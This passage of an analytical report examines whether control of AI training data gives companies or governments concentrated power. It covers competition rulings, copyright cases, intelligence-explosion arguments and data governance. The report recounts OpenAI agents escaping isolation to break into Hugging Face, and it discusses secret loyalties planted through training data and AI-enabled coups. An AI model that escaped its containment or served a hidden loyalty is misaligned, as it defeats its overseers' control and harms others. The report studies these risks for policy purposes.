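The European remedy fits the problem better because it keeps supplying data. It still leaves gaps for breaking news and for local queries, since Google will make locations less precise. It also excludes some small companies. To qualify, a search engine needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of operation there or more than €50 million in investment.

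Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* identifies another weakness. Google can charge little more than its costs, so it has almost nothing to gain from the sales and good reason to delay them or make the data less useful. Bluewin's *Brussels Puts Pressure on Alphabet* reports a different objection from Google, that the decision could expose Europeans' private searches to unknown companies. The Commission answers that recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment and pass independent audits.

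### Competition authorities on foundation models

No comparable ruling exists for the data used to train foundation models. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its first report on these models, in September 2023, that developers relied mostly on public data, and it was unsure whether private data would become essential. By April 2024 it was more worried. It had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies, and warned that companies controlling data, chips and expertise could restrict competitors' access to them.

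In June 2024, the French competition authority counted data among the high barriers to entry and concluded that large digital companies had privileged access to it through their own services and their deals with content owners. It had some direct evidence from a case three months earlier, when it fined Google €250 million, partly for training its chatbot Bard on news publishers' content without telling them.

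In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff wrote in 2023 that control over data could keep newcomers out, though merely having a lot of it was legal. In January 2025 the agency published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, based on documents it had ordered the companies to provide. Staff warned that the deals could give cloud companies sensitive information unavailable to others. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair days later, dissented from part of the study. In July, the White House told the agency to review earlier investigations that might burden AI innovation.

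The authorities differ mainly on whether private data is already a barrier or might become one. In July 2024 the British, American and EU authorities jointly named large amounts of data as a key input that a few companies could come to control. But none of them measured how much private data improves a model, so their reports are better evidence of which companies hold data than of whether that data gives them a lead.

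A later European case concerns hoarding more directly. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of YouTube videos, out of concern that Google trains its own models on them while YouTube's terms forbid competing developers to do the same. Opening an investigation does not establish a violation, but the outcome could show whether a regulator considers such a restriction illegal.

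### Copyright: three rulings and a settlement

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier uses the work for a new purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the original. Three federal judges applied this test to AI training in 2025, all without a trial. Their rulings do not bind other courts.

The first case shows how copyright can help an owner hoard data. Ross Intelligence asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross would be a competitor. Ross then trained its system on legal memos a contractor had written from Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that this was not fair use, partly because Ross meant to compete with Westlaw. Ross had already closed in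 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Its product was not generative AI, so the decision may not extend to chatbots.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train language models on books without permission, and could scan printed books that it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use.

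Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing works. He also doubted that having to pay would stop AI development, because companies expecting large profits could find ways to compensate authors.

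Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to delete or retrain any model. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it does not license future training, and authors can still sue over what the models produce. Judge Alsup gave it preliminary approval in September 2025.

### Does copyright favour incumbents?

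Frazier (2024) argues in *Unlocking AI for All* that requiring licences would favour rich companies, because large developers could absorb the cost while small ones might not survive. The $1.5 billion settlement equals about two weeks of Anthropic's current compute spending, but more than ten years of MiniMax's spending on research compute at its 2025 rate.

However, the settlement was a penalty for piracy, not the market price of books. Under Alsup's ruling, a newcomer could buy used copies and scan them. If buying and scanning each book cost $20, for example, half a million books would cost $10 million. If other courts follow him, books will be a minor obstacle for any well-funded developer.

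The opposite argument is that free use favours developers that collected their data early. Fair use permits copying but does not give anyone a right to access sites that block crawlers. Frazier points out that some of the methods OpenAI used to gather data would no longer work or would be more likely to break the law. An early developer can keep both the data it collected and the models it trained on that data.

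Both arguments can be right, because one is about what permission costs and the other is about how hard it is to get access. A strict licensing rule that applied only to future copying would be worst for newcomers, since established developers would keep what they had already taken for free. Fees set as a share of revenue would be easier on newcomers than fixed prices, but they would not help a company like Ross if the data's owner refused to license it to competitors.

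### Public data banks

Frazier proposes that public authorities create data banks for small developers and researchers. The US government publishes more than 300,000 datasets on Data.gov, but it did not select them for AI training. In Europe, more than 16 countries have pledged to help assemble language data through the Alliance for Language Technologies. Frazier leaves open who should run the banks, when a growing start-up should lose access, and whether users should have to publish their results or pay a share of their income.

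A public data bank would add little to Common Crawl and the Common Pile if it held only ordinary text. It could add much more by including data that public bodies control, such as health records, if privacy law allowed it. Offering the same records to every qualified developer would prevent the kind of exclusive access that Beraja and colleagues warned about. But the bank couldn't supply records of how people use ChatGPT or Google's products unless a law forced OpenAI and Google to contribute them.

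### Summaries of training data

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets, the most heavily scraped websites and whether they used licensed, synthetic or user data, but they give amounts only in broad ranges. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the requirement began.

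Early compliance was poor among leading developers. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published training data summaries. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. In March 2026 they could find no proper summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Small teams had managed to produce summaries, so the work involved is not a convincing excuse. The Commission could not enforce the duty to publish them until August 2026, and Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were taking advantage of the delay.

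Disclosing the sources of training data cannot alone remove a developer's advantage, because it doesn't give competitors any data. Regulators could learn from it whether a developer depends on sources that nobody else can use, which they would need to know before ordering the developer to share them. Developers that stay silent don't necessarily have such sources, because a detailed summary would also help copyright owners sue them.

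## From a data advantage to concentrated power

Courts and competition authorities ask whether data gives a company lasting market power. Some writers on AI safety fear a much larger advantage, a decisive lead in AI. Nobody has ever had such a lead, so the argument rests on scenarios. The credibility of each scenario depends on the conditions it requires, and the evidence for some of these conditions is much better than for others.

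### What a decisive lead would be

The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder dominate the world. In Bostrom's account, it matters how long a lead the top project has and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A six-month lead matters little if the change takes decades, because rivals reach each stage soon after the leader, but if it takes weeks, the leader could finish before anyone else has started.

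A project might also not use such an advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to rule the world. Bostrom thinks an AI project might show less restraint, because it could act at lower cost and with less risk of failure.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue from economics that if AI could do any cognitive work, the market for AI models would be the whole economy. They expect concentration in this market to bring its winners unprecedented political and social power. But they don't explain how a company would turn sales into political power, and even a large company normally has to obey the law.

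*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, suggests that AI could do much of the work of the soldiers, officials and technicians whose cooperation people have always needed to seize power. It describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that their makers built in, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable models.

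A data advantage could feed into concentrated power by at least three routes, each with its own premises.

| Route | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Private research records speed up automation; progress then accelerates; rivals can't catch up; the developer controls its own AI |
| Economic dependence | A few AI companies acquire the working knowledge of whole industries; customers can't leave; governments can't regulate the companies |
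| State power | A government has the data; AI replaces people whose cooperation it used to need; courts, legislatures and the public can't stop it |

### A developer whose models improve their successors

A developer's own research produces data that nobody else has, including the code and results of every experiment, failed attempts, and researchers' discussions of what to try next. Published papers leave out most of the failures. Experiments are also easy to turn into training tasks, because a model can predict a result and a grader can check the prediction against the actual result.

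Wen, Si and colleagues tested a version of this with public data in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They asked language models to predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better. Existing frontier models did no better than chance. A model they fine-tuned on about 6,000 pairs, which could also look up related papers, was right 77 per cent of the time. On questions about language processing, it scored 64 per cent, while human experts scored 49 per cent. This is good evidence that models can learn research judgement from records of past experiments. But any developer can read those papers, and no outsider has measured how much private records would add.

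*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists companies' "unmatched data" on their own workflows among the reasons AI research may be automated before most other work. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August 2026.

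Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion in which years of AI progress would take months or less, because better models would do more of the research that produces even better models. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

### Ideas, compute or data as the limit

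Whether progress accelerates depends partly on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists summarise this in a number, r, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research. If r is 1.5, doubling total effort makes software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. Because the number of researchers has more than doubled, the next doubling of effort takes less time. If r is 0.8, the same chips can run only 1.7 times as many, and progress slows.

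Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, from three areas of AI research, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill attribute the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence.

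Past software progress also happened while compute was growing quickly, and some improvements work much better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates that better algorithms made pretraining 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7.

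If progress is half as fast when training compute is constant, r is also half as large, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Halving Ho and Whitfill's range gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold of 1. The halving is uncertain because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the move to the transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also notes that some analyses underestimated past software progress, and that correcting this makes an intelligence explosion look more likely.

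Compute could also limit how many ideas AI researchers can test. A huge AI workforce could make rapid progress with a fixed number of chips if careful thought can replace some experiments, but most of that workforce would be waiting for chips if every idea needs a large experiment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this with two models and data from four leading developers. One model supports the possibility of rapid progress, but the other, which assumes that researchers must make their experiments larger as frontier models grow, supports a compute bottleneck. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that assumption is correct.

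In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), data helps produce AI's abilities, while compute for experiments helps AI find better algorithms. A shortage of data would therefore make AI systems less capable researchers, while a shortage of experimental compute would limit what even very capable systems could discover.

Forethought's article on data predicts that data will matter most before research is fully automated. Models still don't transfer skills very well from one task to another, so a developer may need examples or practice tasks for most parts of the research process, perhaps including recordings of researchers' screens. A developer with good private records could get through this stage sooner.

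After that, the article expects two slowdowns:

- **Old records become less useful.** Today's models learned about the transformer from a huge number of papers, tutorials and programs. A new method that AI invented would have no such literature, so models would at first understand it less well.
- **Better data becomes harder to make.** Developers can now hire experts or copy existing software. To go beyond the best human work, AI would have to construct examples and tasks that are better than any that exist.

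The article considers it unlikely that these slowdowns would make an explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer, is more sceptical. It argues that skills such as research taste and running enormous computing clusters depend on unwritten knowledge, or on studies nobody has done yet, and that even ambitious plans to create that data would take months or years.

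Both accounts weaken the case that an existing archive gives a developer a decisive advantage. Records of thousands of old transformer experiments would lose much of their value as soon as AI invented something better. Records of experiments with the new method would be more valuable, but a developer would have them because it had the chips to run those experiments. Private research data is therefore mostly a result of having compute. If two developers had similar compute, though, the one with better data could automate its research first.

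### A four-month lead when progress is ten times faster

Even a small head start would matter more if progress sped up. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month lead is worth about 5 points. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast, and the follower's did the same four months later, the gap would grow to about 47 points in those four months and stay there while both kept up the new pace.

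| Lead | At today's pace | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 point | 4 points | 12 points |
| Four months | 5 points | 14 points | 47 points |
| Seven months | 8 points | 25 points | 82 points |

In November 2026, the best model was 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024. A 47-point gap would be like having today's best model while the nearest competitor had only the best one from mid-2024. If private research records added one month to the lead, they would account for 12 of the 47 points.

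The example assumes that the follower stays exactly four months behind. The follower could fall further back if it had less compute or could no longer distil the leader's best model, or it could catch up by hiring the leader's researchers or stealing the model. A leader that ran short of chips or data might slow down before the gap came close to 47 points.

Index points also don't measure power. An AI that was far better at hacking or weapons design might give its holder a decisive lead, but new weapons also need tests, factories and materials. Chan and colleagues say that AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give others time to respond.

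The developer would also have to control its own AI. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. If a developer's systems behaved like this on a larger scale, the developer would not gain the power described in the scenario, although the result could be worse for everyone else.

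Governments could still intervene, since data centres are large, stay in one place and need a lot of electricity. But they would have to know what was happening, and developers use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either cover this use poorly or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest standard reports on how much research AI is doing and, for some companies, independent auditors on site. (The paper's contributors include OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, as well as Tom Davidson, who also worked on the analysis of coups.)

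### When an industry's knowledge sits with its AI supplier

A company could become powerful without winning a research race if much of the economy could no longer work without it. This could begin in one way if AI companies absorb their customers' know-how, as Dinneen and Vagle fear they will.

Forethought's article on data considers how quickly AI could learn ordinary jobs, assuming it can learn from about as much experience as a person needs, which today's models cannot do. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. At $50 an hour, for example, the recordings would cost about $35 million per occupation, or $35 billion for a thousand occupations. That is less than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. So for general skills, access to the data would probably depend on capital.

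Knowledge that belongs to a single company is harder to buy, because many firms depend on it to stay ahead of their competitors. According to the article, their reluctance to sell will probably weaken. An AI company could offer more than the knowledge is worth to its owner, or train a separate model that only that firm can use.

The second arrangement protects a firm from its competitors but may leave it dependent on its supplier. Suppose an insurer trained a model on its claims records and then dismissed its claims staff. If it couldn't move the model to another provider, it would have to accept higher prices or rebuild the department. The insurer could avoid this if its contract let it keep the training records and use them with another provider.

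Korinek and Vipra put more weight on the cost of building models. They accept that data feedback loops exist but say that user data "is not the main source of quality gains". The number of developers a market can support depends on how fast costs grow compared with sales. If customers together pay $60 billion a year beyond the cost of running the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion, the market can support six developers, but only two if the cost of staying at the frontier rises to $30 billion and sales stay the same.

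They also describe how quickly such a market can change. When they circulated the first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a large lead over every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4.

Even if the economy depended on two or three AI companies, regulation could keep them from controlling it. Korinek and Vipra compare AI models to electricity, which almost every business needs, and note that US law stops utilities from charging similar customers unreasonably different prices. They suggest similar rules for AI, along with common technical standards to make switching providers easier. Regulators could also make a company store some data separately and forbid it from using that data for new models.

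These rules would work only if governments could enforce them. They would struggle to do so if the tax office, the courts and the army all ran on the same company's models, because the company could threaten to withdraw its service. A government could respond by using several suppliers, running open-weight models on its own computers or taking over the company's data centres. The step from economic dependence to political control is the weakest part of this scenario because it requires the government to have given up these alternatives, in addition to the company having acquired its customers' knowledge.

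### A government that needs fewer people

Governments already have tax files, border records, phone records and camera footage that no company could lawfully collect. In the past, they often lacked enough people to examine it all. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of 16 million.

Language models remove much of that limit. If 50 million people each wrote 2,000 tokens of messages a day, a government that could intercept them would have 100 billion tokens a day to read. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, reading them all with a model would cost about $37 million a year. The model would make mistakes, but an oppressive government might not mind accusing innocent people.

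In this scenario, the surveillance data is essential, but the state usually has it already. AI has made it cheaper to use. The state wouldn't need a lead over other AI developers, since an open-weight model several months behind the frontier can read messages well enough. Beraja and colleagues' studies of Chinese police purchases suggest that older and narrower technology has already helped a state reduce protests.

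A government that can monitor people still needs someone to enforce its orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people who have to go along with a seizure of power. AI can probably replace analysts and clerks sooner than soldiers and police officers, because there is still too little data to train useful robots. A leader who had automated the ministries might therefore still depend on the army.

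Training data could also be used to give a model the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Someone inside a developer could add examples that teach a model to serve one person in certain situations. This might take very little data and not improve the model's general performance. Secrecy would then be dangerous even if the data had no commercial value, because auditors who couldn't see the post-training data would find the loyalty harder to detect. Davidson et al. recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules that stop AI from helping with coups, and access to powerful models for more than one institution.

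Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could turn a country's small military lead over its rivals into a decisive one, for instance in cyberwarfare. Rivals who expected this might attack first. Domestic surveillance records would contribute little to such a lead, which would depend far more on models and compute.

Limits on data can strengthen the familiar checks on a government: courts, elections, a free press and officials who refuse illegal orders. A law that keeps health, tax and police records apart makes it harder for one office to build a complete picture of every citizen, and encrypted messaging prevents that office from obtaining some material at all. Chan and colleagues add that governments could publish the rules their AI systems follow and require those systems to obey the law. These measures all work better before a government automates its bureaucracy than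 afterwards.

### Why some people prefer fewer developers

If a data advantage left only a few frontier developers, some risks might fall. A safety agreement among three developers requires trust between three pairs of rivals, while one among twenty requires trust between 190 pairs. Regulators could also place inspectors in three companies more easily than in twenty.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. Letting the teams know one another's progress usually does too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions.

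Korinek and Vipra, who generally want more competition, accept part of this argument. They write that if AI comes to pose serious safety risks, protecting people from greater harm will have to take priority over competition. They add that it might then no longer be feasible to release highly capable models openly, even though doing so would be very good for the economy.

Spreading dangerous material also makes a leak more likely. If each holder of a dangerous dataset had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 3 per cent with three holders and 18 per cent with twenty.

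People who fear concentrated power reply that this argument leaves out misuse by the data holders. If three companies can easily agree on safety, they can also agree on prices or on what to hide from regulators. A government might abuse its powers too. Chan and colleagues give the example of badly designed rules that let it slow down every developer except a favoured one. Two companies can also race as hard as ten, so having few developers doesn't guarantee restraint.

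Which side is right depends partly on which danger is more likely. If many developers could soon build models that help amateurs make biological weapons, limiting the number of developers would be more attractive. If the more likely danger is an official or executive who uses AI to escape all control, having several independent developers is a valuable safeguard. Neither side has good estimates of how likely these dangers are.

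### Data as a point of control

Governments don't have to choose between sharing all data and leaving it with a few companies. In Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, the central idea is that data can help governments control dangerous AI. They make five main proposals:

1. Data producers should plant hidden markers that reveal whether a developer has trained on their material without permission.
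2. Developers should filter dangerous content out of training data.
3. Developers and data vendors should have to report on their datasets.
4. They should protect datasets, and the methods for generating data, against theft.
5. Vendors should check who their customers are.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes a related case against rules that apply only to the largest models. A small model trained on dangerous material may be riskier than a large one trained without it, and a rule based on compute would miss the small model.

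Filtering has some experimental support. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, without harming the models' other abilities. When the researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. But the models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool, so filtering does not protect against an attacker who already has the documents.

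Biological models raise a similar problem. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Many of these viruses' genetic sequences are in public databases, and Evo 2's weights are public too, so someone with the right skills could train it on them. Restrictions would work better for new laboratory results, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread, because officials can decide who gets access before anyone publishes them.

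Such limits need not create a powerful monopoly. Data on dangerous pathogens is a tiny part of what a general-purpose model learns from, and a public body could let vetted researchers from several organisations use it in secure facilities. Rules that force companies to share data could likewise exclude hazardous material. Search queries with personal details removed pose little risk of mass harm, but the best tasks a developer uses to train models to hack could help any recipient build a dangerous model. A competition authority that ordered a company to share all its training data might therefore spread the hazard along with the benefit.

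Some of Hausenloy and colleagues' proposals could help with both misuse and concentrated power. Regulators would learn from dataset reports which developers have dangerous material and which have data that nobody else can get. Other proposals involve a trade-off between the two concerns. Better security makes theft less likely but also helps a company keep ordinary commercial data from its rivals, and sellers could use customer checks as an excuse to turn away small or foreign buyers.

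Data is also harder to control than chips, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, because people can copy it and use AI to generate more. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy warn that synthetic data could weaken controls on both data and compute and help malicious users. If a model can work out dangerous biological information for itself, restricting access to the original records will achieve less, and governments will have to control access to the model.
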